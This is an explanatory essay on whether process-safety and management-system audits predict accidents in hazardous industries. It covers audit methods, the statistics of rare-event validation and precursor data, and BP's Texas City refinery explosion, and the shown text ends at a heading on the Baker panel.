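# Whether process and management-system audits predict safety outcomes in hazardous industries

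## What a management-system audit checks, and what it would mean for it to predict accidents

A management-system audit is a structured check of whether an organisation has, and follows, policies, procedures and controls for managing risk. Refineries, chemical plants, mines, airlines and hospitals all undergo such audits, and bank supervisors do something similar when they grade a bank's management. In hazardous industries the audit usually covers the safety management system, the organised set of responsibilities, procedures, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation controls its hazards. The method comes from accounting. Blewett and O'Keeffe recount in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* that companies first commissioned audits of their books to hold managers to account, inform decisions and give markets confidence.

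Directors, insurers, customers and regulators all act on audit results, so it matters how much a good result lowers the probability of a serious accident. Several sites with good results later had disasters, which shows that a good result does not guarantee safety but not how much it lowers the risk. The question is hardest to answer for developers of advanced AI, because the catastrophes that an audit of them would guard against are rare or have never happened.

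### One audit, from scope to follow-up

When a large company's head office audits one of its chemical plants, someone must first choose what to check, because no team has time for everything. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2023), a guide from a unit of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends starting from the plant's own hazard assessment, which identifies the accidents that could kill many people and the controls meant to prevent them. If that assessment is poor, even a thorough audit may check the wrong things. In the United States, much of the scope comes from a federal rule on process safety management. *How to Minimize Audit Findings*, a 2017 conference paper, describes audits that covered all 14 elements of the rule.

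The auditors then request documents and read them before visiting the site. There they read more documents, watch work in progress, look at equipment and talk to staff. Allford's *The process safety audit* reports a survey of large multinationals in the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body. Every respondent used documents and observation, and all but one used interviews. The exception cited cultural difficulties, which Allford links with language difficulties. Most let the audit team decide which equipment, tasks and people to sample. Some gave the team a sampling plan, and the rest sampled at random. With any of these methods, what the auditors see depends partly on chance, because dangerous activities such as start-ups are infrequent and the night shift is hard to reach.

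Much of the sampling concerns records. An auditor might draw twenty files from a register of plant modifications and check that each holds a hazard review and an engineer's signature. A complete file is better evidence that someone signed than that anyone thought hard about the hazard.

At the end of the audit, the team compares what it saw with the standard and writes its findings. The 2017 conference paper sorts them into breaches of regulation, departures from good engineering practice, and matters for local attention. Some programmes also give an overall score. Site managers respond with corrective actions, and head office should then check that the work was done. For this stage, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests measuring how many days overdue open findings are and what share of findings repeat earlier ones. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021)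 proposes a full audit every five years, so that some of the people who took part in the last one are still there.

*A descriptive study of the OHS management auditing methods* compared 17 audit methods used in Ontario's public sector and found wide variation, as well as departures from international auditing standards. A good result in one audit programme may therefore mean something quite different from a good result in another.

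### Who audits, and what else goes by the name

The head-office audit just described is internal. Over half of the companies in Allford's survey staffed such audits entirely with people from other sites of the same business. These auditors know where problems tend to occur, but they may overlook the same things as the site they are auditing. In a customer audit, a buyer audits a supplier. In a third-party audit, an outside body audits the company, often at the company's expense. If the outside body formally states that the company meets a published standard, the result is a certification.

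An inspection is a direct check of equipment, conditions or conduct against rules, usually by a public authority. The safety practitioner Robotham writes in *Auditing OHS management systems* that "you inspect things and you audit systems". Organisations do not keep to this distinction. WorkSafe WA (2025), the safety regulator of Western Australia, oversees 22 major hazard facilities through specialist inspectors and publishes a yearly analysis of findings from site audits. After four fatal accidents in 2009, the oil company Total carried out what it called a general safety inspection at 13 French sites, and reported on management-system topics such as risk analysis, subcontractors and management of competence. A supervisory rating is a grade that a regulator, such as a bank supervisor, gives after combining its own examination with other data.

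### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety means preventing leaks, fires, explosions and other large releases of energy or hazardous material. Personal safety means preventing everyday work injuries such as falls, cuts and strains. A plant can be good at one and bad at the other because the causes differ. Handrails, tidy walkways and gloves help prevent falls and cuts, but they don't prevent explosions, which typically require several technical barriers to fail together, such as a level gauge, an alarm and a relief system. Injuries are also frequent enough for a manager to track their rate from year to year, while a plant with a growing risk of explosion may have a clean record until one happens. Precursor events, smaller failures such as gas leaks that could have grown into a major accident, are a closer guide to that risk.

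Auditors can focus on personal safety when process safety matters more. Le Coze and Dupré (2012) interviewed technicians, engineers and managers, mainly in the chemical industry, who complained that auditors checked whether people used the pedestrian crossings inside the factory when a question about a process sensor would have mattered more. Two thirds of the companies in Allford's survey covered process safety within a general audit of safety, health and environment. This reduces the number of site visits, but few auditors know all of those subjects well.

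### Predicting accidents and preventing them

People who ask whether audits "work" may want to know how well an audit result forecasts later accidents or failures (its predictive validity), or how much the audit or certificate itself changes safety (its treatment effect). An insurer deciding whether to cover a plant mainly needs the forecast, while a government deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know the treatment effect.

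A table with invented figures shows the forecast most clearly. Suppose auditors visit 1,000 plants and mark each one sound or unsound, and 20 of the plants have a major accident in the following year.

| | Major accident | No major accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked unsound | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| Marked sound | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of organisations that have an accident in a year, before any audit result is known. In this example it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of organisations with an accident that the audit had marked unsound, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of organisations without an accident that the audit had marked sound, here 784 of 980, or 80%. Of the 792 organisations marked sound, 8 have an accident, which is about 1%, or half the base rate. Of the 208 marked unsound, 12 have an accident,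 which is 5.8%, or roughly three times the base rate, and the other 196 have none.

When accidents are rare there is a convenient approximation:

risk after a good result ≈ base rate × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

With the figures above, the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half. Suppose instead that auditors pass nearly every plant, marking as unsound only 5% of those that will have an accident and 2% of the rest. The multiplier becomes 0.95 ÷ 0.98, so a good result lowers the risk by only about 3%. This is range restriction, the loss of predictive power when nearly every organisation receives the same high score. Real major accidents are also much rarer than one plant in fifty each year, so the accident column is very hard to fill from actual records.

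The treatment effect can distort the same table. Suppose that managers at the 12 correctly marked plants repair the faults in time and none of those plants has an accident. The records would then contain only the eight accidents at plants with good results, and the measured sensitivity would be zero, although the audits had prevented 12 accidents. It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and credit audits with a low accident rate they did not cause. Well-run companies may score well and have few accidents without the audit changing anything. If safer companies are also the ones that seek or keep certificates, certified companies will have fewer accidents even when certification has no effect. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

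A more basic question is whether two audit teams would give the same plant the same result. The Institute for Work & Health's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (2005) reviewed research on the reliability and validity of these audits, including those of process safety. Allford adopts the review's distinction between errors that come from the auditor, through incompetence, bias or lack of independence, and errors that come from the procedure, such as a vague standard or a bad choice of whom to interview.

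### Four routes from a passed audit to a disaster

An audited organisation can still have a disaster in four ways: the hazard was outside the audit's scope, the auditor looked for it but missed it, the auditor found it but nobody fixed it, or the organisation hid it.

Le Coze and Dupré's fieldwork illustrates the scope problem, though no accident followed in their account. Teams of two or three trained auditors had spent two or three days, sometimes more, at a site of an international group. Le Coze and Dupré also spent several days there, asking open questions. They learned that a new director made decisions differently from his predecessor, that a younger process engineer had replaced the experienced safety manager, that policies on subcontracting, training and recruitment had changed, and that staff sometimes had to adapt procedures under production pressure. None of this appeared in the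 audits, which covered the items of the management system one at a time, an approach the researchers call the "drawer effect".

Gyenes documents a case in which auditors examined a plant's safety systems but missed serious faults. In November 2014 about 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped in the insecticide unit of a chemical plant and killed four workers. The plant had gas detectors, and in 2007 an external auditor had judged the detection system to be in conformance because it existed, without asking whether it would protect anyone. The alarms were set to go off above the permitted exposure ceiling, and they did not reach the staff. One third-party audit and six self-audits followed before the accident, but none led to effective correction of the plant's serious process safety deficiencies. Lack of time only partly explains this, because compliance audits between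 2012 and 2014 took five times as long as external audits and were no more successful. The British safety regulator found a similar problem at the Buncefield fuel depot, which burned in 2005. Auditors there had asked whether a system was in place, but had not tested its quality or checked that anyone used it.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen people, is the standard example of auditors giving a warning that managers did not act on. Such a case is hard to classify in the two-by-two table. If the site received an acceptable overall grade, a researcher who has only the grades will count a miss, even though the auditors found the problem and wrote it down.

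Concealment ranges from forged records to coached answers, and the milder forms seem to be common. People in the plants that Le Coze and Dupré studied had learned what to say to satisfy auditors, and Allford cites a published guide for audited companies on how to take control of an audit from the auditors.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have done but did not. They sorted nine kinds of failure into four groups: misjudging how serious a threat was, letting known problems deteriorate, confusion about the audit's purpose and scope, and a lack of focus on critical hazards. The last group includes what they call "failing silently", where auditors miss a threat while praising the site's performance. Concealment is not a separate group. The reports are evidence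 of how audits fail but not of how often, because they leave out plants where the audit worked or where the same weaknesses never led to an accident. Le Coze and Dupré quote a remark popular among disaster researchers, that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time". If so, investigators will find neglected problems after almost any accident.

### The critique of auditing as ritual, and the defence

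Some critics think that these failures follow from the nature of auditing and that better auditors would not fix them. The best-known statement of this view is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, who drew on finance, medicine and environmental management. Power argued that outsiders cannot easily audit an organisation's actual performance, so organisations build formal systems that outsiders can audit. Auditors gradually come to examine the system instead of the performance, and their assurance then covers little beyond the system. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for the wider phenomenon of safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted.

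Blewett and O'Keeffe extend the argument to workplace safety in South Australia. In Allford's summary, the faults they identify include paperwork for its own sake, trouble with scoring, and auditors who lack independence or competence. Scoring is a particular problem where bonuses depend on it, because site managers then have a reason to dispute the score and little reason to volunteer a weakness. Le Coze and Dupré saw the effects of scoring in a company whose head office ranked its sites from audit data. Head office thought the tool was effective, but the safety engineers at those sites doubted its quality.

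Defenders of audits accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. Chaplin and Hale, who studied the International Safety Rating System, a commercial audit scheme, in a petrochemical company in the 1990s, judged audits valuable on the whole. They added that the scheme suited organisations used to paperwork and would be less suitable for those that must improvise. Gyenes argues that without an effective audit programme, weaknesses in a safety system will go unidentified or uncorrected. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient-safety failures in England, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with large reductions in harm after they made formal safety management a legal requirement. Honest checking of controls is only one of the four elements of that management, so the reductions are evidence for the four elements together and do not isolate the contribution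 of audits.

Some of the complaints about audits suggest ways to improve them. The engineers whom Le Coze and Dupré interviewed did not want audits abolished, and many preferred "cross auditing", in which someone who does the same job at another site comes to look, because that person goes straight to the important equipment. Texas City also counts against the strongest form of Power's thesis, since auditors there produced accurate findings that were unwelcome.

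Both camps argue mostly from fieldwork, experience and accident reports, but their dispute depends on how often auditors catch the weaknesses that matter, which this evidence cannot establish. The IChemE Safety Centre proposes a measure that comes close to tracking this. After each incident or near miss, a company would record whether the investigators found a management-system weakness that earlier auditors could have detected but missed. Near misses are common enough for a single company to start counting these cases.

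## How much data it takes to test an audit against rare disasters

Suppose a company runs 20 chemical plants, all of them pass their audits every year, and none has had a major accident in ten years. That is 200 site-years of operation (20 sites times ten years). Directors may take this record as evidence that the audits work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often plants like these have major accidents anyway.

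### What a clean record can show

Statisticians often model rare accidents as a Poisson process, in which every site has the same small chance of an accident at every moment, whatever has happened before. If the yearly rate per site is λ, the expected number of accidents in n site-years is λn, and the probability of having none at all is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

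e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n site-years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the yearly accident rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to apply the rule to their own results. In the published series of keyhole operations he checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

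For the company with 20 plants, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% a year. The European Commission (2025) counts over 11,000 installations under its directive on major industrial hazards, and an average of just under 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022. That is about 0.2% per installation per year, so the company's accident-free decade is compatible with a rate seven times the European average. A company with an average accident rate would have a two-in-three chance of the same record. To show that its rate is below average, the company would need 1,500 site-years without an accident, which would take its 20 plants 75 years.

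The rule of three uses only the plants' clean record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much other knowledge can change the answer. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has such a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk. If doctors initially believe that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, the same data give an upper bound of 0.11%. Most of the difference comes from the starting belief. Likewise, a company that starts out confident that its audited plants are safe will still be confident after a few quiet years, even though it has learned very little from them.

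The Poisson model also leaves out changes at the plant. If managers cut maintenance this year, the last ten years of operation are a poor guide to the next ten.

### Comparing sites that pass with sites that fail

Because a clean record at audited sites gives no comparison with sites that did badly, a better test follows both sites that passed and sites that failed, and counts the accidents in each group. If the groups have equal numbers of site-years and passing sites have half the accident rate of failing sites, two thirds of the accidents should happen at failing sites, compared with half if the audit doesn't predict accidents.

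The researcher's problem is therefore like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, trace this way of comparing accident counts to a paper of 1939. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is, which they call 80% power. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.842, and the number of accidents needed is:

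N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.842 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]²

N = [(0.980 + 0.397) ÷ 0.1667]² ≈ 68

A formula from Gu and colleagues, based on a slightly different approximation, gives about 71 accidents. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is a stricter check. With 68 accidents, the researcher can rule out chance only if at least 43 of them happen at one group's sites. When the true split is two to one, the failing sites have at least 43 about 77% of the time, so the study falls slightly short of 80% power and needs about 72 accidents to reach it. The rough answer of 68 is close enough for planning.

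How many site-years that takes depends on the accident rate. If failing sites have one accident per 10,000 site-years and passing sites one per 20,000, then with n site-years in each group:

n/10,000 + n/20,000 = 68

n ≈ 453,000

The expected counts are about 45 accidents at failing sites and 23 at passing sites, or 68 in total. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, applies its accident-prevention rule to 11,740 facilities. If half of them passed and half failed, collecting the data would take 77 years. Sample-size tables from StatTools, a statistics website, show that each time accidents become ten times rarer, the study needs ten times as many site-years. The wait would be far longer in a field with as few organisations as advanced AI development.

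Audits are easier to test against less extreme accidents, which happen more often. European installations had 68 major accidents in a little over three years, so a study covering the whole continent could in principle collect enough data quickly. But it would need comparable audit results from every site, and the 17 audit methods used in Ontario's public sector alone were far from comparable.

Even with enough accidents, a study could establish only whether the difference in accident rates between companies that pass audits and companies that fail them is due to chance. Gu and colleagues give the example of a study of heart disease among women after menopause. There were 30 cases in about 54,000 person-years among women taking hormones and 60 in about 51,000 among women who were not. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the women who took hormones may have differed from the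 others in ways that also affect the heart. Companies that pass audits may likewise differ from those that fail in other ways that affect accidents.

### What one audit result does to the risk

Forecasting the risk at a single site is a separate problem, which Bayes' rule solves if the audit's accuracy is known. Take a base rate of 0.1% a year, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%. These figures are invented, and the accuracy is generous. After a pass, the risk is:

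(0.001 × 0.20) ÷ (0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.80) = 0.0002 ÷ 0.7994 ≈ 0.025%

After a fail, it is:

(0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.20) = 0.0008 ÷ 0.2006 ≈ 0.4%

Sites that pass have a quarter of the base-rate risk and sites that fail have four times the base rate, so a failing site is 16 times as likely to have an accident as a passing one. An insurer would pay well for such an audit. Yet only about one in 250 failing sites has an accident within the year, and even if their risk stayed at 0.4% a year for thirty years, nearly nine in ten would have no accident in that time.

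This happens with any test for something rare. Winkler and colleagues describe a programme that screened newborn babies for genetic disorders, in which the daughter of one of the authors was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. They estimated that the test gave a false positive for only one healthy baby in 14,000, but because the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, they put the probability that she had it at 5.3%. The audit in the example above wrongly fails one safe site in five. A fail from such an audit is a reason to look harder at the site, and its managers can't refute the finding by pointing out that the site hasn't had an explosion.

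A disaster at a site that passed its audit is some evidence against the audit, but does not refute it. If an audit has 80% sensitivity, one accident in five still happens at a site that passed. With a worthless audit that passes 80% of sites at random, four in five do. Someone who began by thinking the audit equally likely to be good or worthless should therefore, after one such disaster, think it four times as likely to be worthless as good. That calculation holds only if the disaster was chosen without regard to the site's audit result. Critics of auditing naturally pick disasters at sites that had passed, and a list compiled that way would look the same however good the audits were.

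### Why inquiries cannot supply the missing numbers

Public inquiries, like the accident reports that Hutchinson and colleagues searched, cover only organisations that had a disaster. Researchers call this selection on the outcome. Inquiries can therefore help to estimate an audit's sensitivity but not its specificity. Finding overdue maintenance at nine in ten disaster sites would help to predict disasters if three in ten other sites had the same problem, but not if nine in ten did.

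In a case-control study, a researcher compares the audit results of sites that had an accident with those of a random sample of sites that had none. If passing only halves the accident rate, the study still needs about 70 disasters, but the researcher doesn't have to follow sites for hundreds of thousands of site-years.

Testing a highly accurate audit would take far less data. The audit in the Bayes example fails about 20% of ordinary sites and 80% of those that go on to have an accident. If six sites had disasters, there is a 90% chance that at least four of them would have failed the audit beforehand. If the audit were worthless and failed 20% of sites at random, the chance would be less than 2%. So if real audits were that accurate, a short list of disasters with comparable audit results could show it, provided that managers had not repaired the failing sites first. The enormous samples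 are needed only if audits are modestly accurate, which is more realistic.

### Why a finding of "no correlation" may mean little

Suppose a researcher follows 200 plants, half of which passed their audits, for ten years. At the European rate of 0.2% a year, the researcher can expect four accidents. Even if all four happen at plants that failed, a split that lopsided, in either direction, would arise by chance 12.5% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. The study would probably find no significant relation between audits and accidents, however good the audits were.

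Altman (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, found the same mistake in medicine. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The mistake was more serious for clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value, although the trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, found that the misreading is still common in leading medical journals. A study that finds no effect of audits is informative only if its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible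 with the data, excludes effects large enough to matter.

Range restriction makes null results even more likely. The requirement of 68 accidents was calculated for a case where half of all sites fail the audit. If only 5% fail and the other assumptions stay the same, the study needs roughly 220 accidents and over 4 million site-years, because few accidents happen in the small group of failing sites.

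A narrow range of numerical audit scores also makes their relation to safety harder to detect. Suppose audit scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the rate of gas leaks across all sites, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the researcher sees only sites whose scores vary a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.19, assuming a straight-line relation. The researcher would then need more than 200 sites to detect it, instead of about 30.

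Audit scores can bunch together because the weakest sites have closed or improved. The remaining sites then really are alike, and the audit might still identify a bad site if one appeared. Scores can also bunch together because auditors have become lenient or sites have learned how to earn points, in which case the scores no longer reflect the differences between sites. When nearly every site has a top score, as happened with star ratings in South African mines, the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

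### Counting smaller events instead

Researchers usually address this problem by counting precursor events instead of disasters. If failing sites have one gas leak per ten site-years and passing sites have half as many, the two groups together will have 68 leaks after about 450 site-years each, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Researchers could get that much data from 45 sites of each kind in ten years. Leak counts help test an audit against disasters only if sites with fewer leaks also have fewer disasters.

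Safety managers have long made a similar assumption because of Heinrich's accident triangle, a ratio he published in 1931 of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. Many companies inferred that reducing near misses and minor injuries would reduce major injuries. Nobody else has had access to his original data, and it isn't clear whether they came from one workplace or a whole industry.

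US mines offer a better test because they must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal agency. Yorio and Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, published an analysis of these reports in 2018, and *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presents its results for the mining industry. The analysis covers 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012, with 668 fatal events. The researchers used each mine's lesser incidents in one year to predict whether someone would die there the next year. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar analysis of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal events.

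The table gives the factor by which one additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal event in the following year. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| One more incident of this kind | 2000–2012, ignoring hours worked | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours worked | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08* | 1.02* | 1.03* |
| Injury without lost days | 1.19* | 1.01 | 1.04* |
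| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10* | 1.01 | 1.02* |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63* | 1.37* | not significant |

Much of the raw relation reflects the size of the mine, since more hours of work bring more incidents of every kind. Adjusting for hours also had a large effect when the researchers grouped mines by total days lost to injury. Mines with more than 100 lost days were 17 times as likely as mines with none to have a fatal event the next year, but only 2.7 times as likely after the adjustment. Moore and colleagues warn that adjusting may hide part of a real effect, so they treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The adjusted figure is the relevant one for judging whether one mine is more dangerous than another of the same size. Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the lost-day categories after trying alternatives.

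Only near misses predicted deaths in both periods after adjustment. Yorio and colleagues attribute the other discrepancies to different years and a different sample of mines. The earlier analysis also entered all four kinds of incident into one model, while the later one tested each separately. The effects are small in both analyses. If each near miss multiplies the odds of a fatal event by 1.03, ten extra near misses raise those odds by about a third, which would still leave a typical mine's yearly risk well below 1%.

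These studies also provide little evidence about disasters. The researchers counted each fatal event once, however many people died, so the explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in 2010 counts the same as a truck accident that killed one person. In both datasets, more than four fifths of the deaths occurred in events that killed only one person. The results modestly support the claim that minor incidents predict individual deaths.

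Yorio and colleagues cite research in two other industries, construction and commercial aviation, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths, possibly because people under pressure to show low numbers had learned not to report incidents. They also cite the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusion, after Texas City, that injury rates do not effectively predict a facility's risk of catastrophe.

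### What a valid precursor must satisfy

Some precursors may work poorly because they arise from different hazards than the disasters they are meant to predict. In the earlier mine dataset, roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but caused only 9% of the deaths, while vehicles and other powered haulage made up less than 1% of the near misses but caused 29% of the deaths. A mine could thus have an excellent near-miss record and still be careless about the hazard most likely to kill someone. A valid precursor has to arise from the same hazard as the disaster and involve failures of the same controls. Bellamy, whom Yorio and colleagues also cite, similarly concluded from 23,000 serious reportable incidents that minor events help explain the causes of severe ones only within the same category of hazard.

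The count must also reflect what happens at the site, not people's willingness to report it. The likelihood of a reported near miss rose by 67% in the year after a fatal event. Yorio and colleagues think that miners had become more likely to report, though some of the rise could be a real increase in danger. Changes in reporting are a particular problem for testing audits, because a good audit may encourage reporting and make a site look worse. Counts are more reliable for events that instruments record automatically or that are too large to hide. Researchers should also define what they will count before they look at the results, since Moore and colleagues found that the strength of the prediction depended on how they defined severity.

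Even a well-recorded precursor from the right hazard covers only part of the path to a disaster:

disaster rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor grows into a disaster

If sites that pass an audit have half as many gas leaks as sites that fail, and a leak is equally likely to explode at either, the passing sites will also have half as many explosions. But a site might reduce its leaks by tightening flanges while its gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves deteriorate. It would then have fewer but more dangerous leaks, and the leak count would overstate how well the audit predicts explosions. Leak counts should therefore be paired with a measure of whether the remaining controls work, such as how often shutdown valves close when tested.

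Someone must still check the precursor against actual disasters, which again requires a large amount of data. But this check does not require audit results, so an industry can pool accident records across companies and countries and do the check once for all audit schemes that use the precursor.

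## Refinery and gas plant disasters: Texas City and Longford

Inquiries can show how a site came to explode after years of audits, because investigators read the audit reports and question the people who received them, but they cannot show how often audits fail. BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005 after auditors and consultants had repeatedly described its dangers. Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, exploded in 1998, about six months after auditors had praised its safety management.

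### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only part of the bottom three metres. When the liquid reached 48 metres, the gauge showed 2.4 metres. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed through the relief valves to a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

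The Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the liquid had risen beyond the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer's records for it. The stack system had also had eight earlier incidents, only two of which led to a safety investigation. These events were precursors of the disaster. BP's process safety auditors visited the refinery in 2001 and 2004, but none of their findings mentioned the unit.

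### What BP's auditors and consultants had reported

They did write a great deal about the refinery as a whole. The table lists the main audits and studies from 2002 onwards, based on the Board's account.

| Date | Source | Main findings | Who received them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study for the new site director | More than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000–2001; serious concern about a major accident; need for $235 million more in maintenance | Executives in London | In October, BP's head of refining told sites to curb spending |
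| October 2002 | Follow-up study of how the site had declined | Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, which led to the equipment problems | BP group managers | A repair programme in 2003, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities, not process units |
| September 2003 | Maintenance review by site managers | The west plant, which included the unit that exploded, fell below the minimum on 22 of 24 measures | Site managers | Crews still put off repairs; a thin pipe burst in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire |
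| September 2003 | Company safety audit | Equipment in poor condition; a "checkbook mentality"; tolerance of overdue safety work | Site leader | Action on the equipment waited for the 2005 budget; a new programme targeted workers' behaviour |
| March 2004 | Process safety audit | No design calculations for many relief valves, a problem known for about ten years; 20% of open actions overdue | Refinery leader and safety departments | By the end of 2004, the site had closed only 33% of actions from process safety investigations |
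| March 2004 | London review of 35 company audits | Business units did not understand or address major hazards; leaders left audit actions open | Head of refining and marketing | He ordered reviews of vehicle safety and of how staff controlled hazardous work |
| January 2005 | Survey and interviews by Telos, a consultancy | Production came before safety; exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Site leaders, then two BP vice-presidents | Site leaders accepted the findings and asked for $41 million more in the 2006 budget |
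| 15 March 2005 | The site's own safety plan | The refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months | Not recorded | The explosion, eight days later |

The 2003 auditors used "checkbook mentality" to mean that managers spent whatever was in the budget and did not ask for enough to deal with the risks they knew about. This helps explain why the same findings kept coming back. The audit disappointed the site leader because "many things have shown up before".

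Texas City stood out among BP's refineries on other measures too. By August 2004, it accounted for over 90% of that year's losses from process safety incidents across BP's refining business. Solomon Associates, a benchmarking firm, ranked it 79th of 82 US refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. In September 2004, a presentation to BP's refining leaders classed the site as high risk. BP therefore had good reason to think Texas City was the refinery most likely to have its next disaster.

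The auditors were much less specific about what would go wrong. The process safety teams had one week to audit a site with about 30 process units, and they looked mainly at management systems rather than at what people did in the units. They reported out-of-date procedures, changes made without safety reviews, and years-old recommendations that nobody had carried out. The Board concluded that BP's auditors had identified many of the deficiencies that caused the explosion. But nobody had warned that operators might overfill this tower, and three formal hazard studies of the unit, in 1993, 1998 and 2003, had missed the possibility.

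Acting on the warnings would therefore have meant improving maintenance, training and procedures across the whole refinery, which would have been slow and expensive. Some of the necessary work was simpler, such as repairing a pressure valve, the tower's level gauge and the sight glass for checking the level by eye. Managers knew before the startup that all three were faulty and went ahead anyway.

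Government inspectors gave less warning than BP's own auditors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had visited the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the danger of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. Inspectors look harder after an explosion, but OSHA had also done very few comprehensive, planned process safety inspections beforehand. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt (2007) told Congress that OSHA had carried out only nine nationwide between 1995 and 2005, none of them at a refinery.

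### Why the injury rate reassured managers

While these reports accumulated, Texas City's injury rate was improving. In July 2004, its managers told the head of refining and marketing that the rate was the best they had ever recorded. But between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at the site but held back because injury rates had improved.

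The injury rate was also a poor measure of deaths. BP counted a death as one injury, the same as a minor wound that needed treatment, so the three deaths at Texas City in 2004 barely changed the rate. The site's 2005 safety plan also warned that staff were not reporting some incidents because they feared the consequences.

BP's bonus scheme gave managers another reason to watch the injury rate. Cost targets made up half of the bonus and safety a tenth, and in 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. BP dropped the completion of process safety actions from the formula in 2003. Their completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to that decision.

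In 2004, three BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of three serious incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They warned that conventional injury figures are a poor guide to process safety.

### The dispute over cost-cutting

The Board also blamed budget cuts. In 1999, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by 25%, and in late 2004 refining executives asked Texas City to cut another 25% from its 2005 budget. The site's leader objected and got less than half of that cut reversed.

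BP denied that cost-cutting had caused the explosion, and some of the Board's figures support that denial. Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–2004, and according to Solomon's benchmarks, the refinery already spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. The Board said that much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. High spending is weak evidence of good maintenance, because a refinery that neglects its equipment for a decade can easily have both high maintenance bills and poor equipment.

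Merritt, who chaired the Board, testified that at least one executive member of BP's board of directors had seen safety audits that linked underinvestment to the risk of a major accident. BP's executives sought the 2005 cut anyway. An independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries after the explosion did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to cut costs. The evidence that warnings reached people with power over the budget is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone knowingly compromised safety to save money.

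### What the Baker panel found about BP's audits

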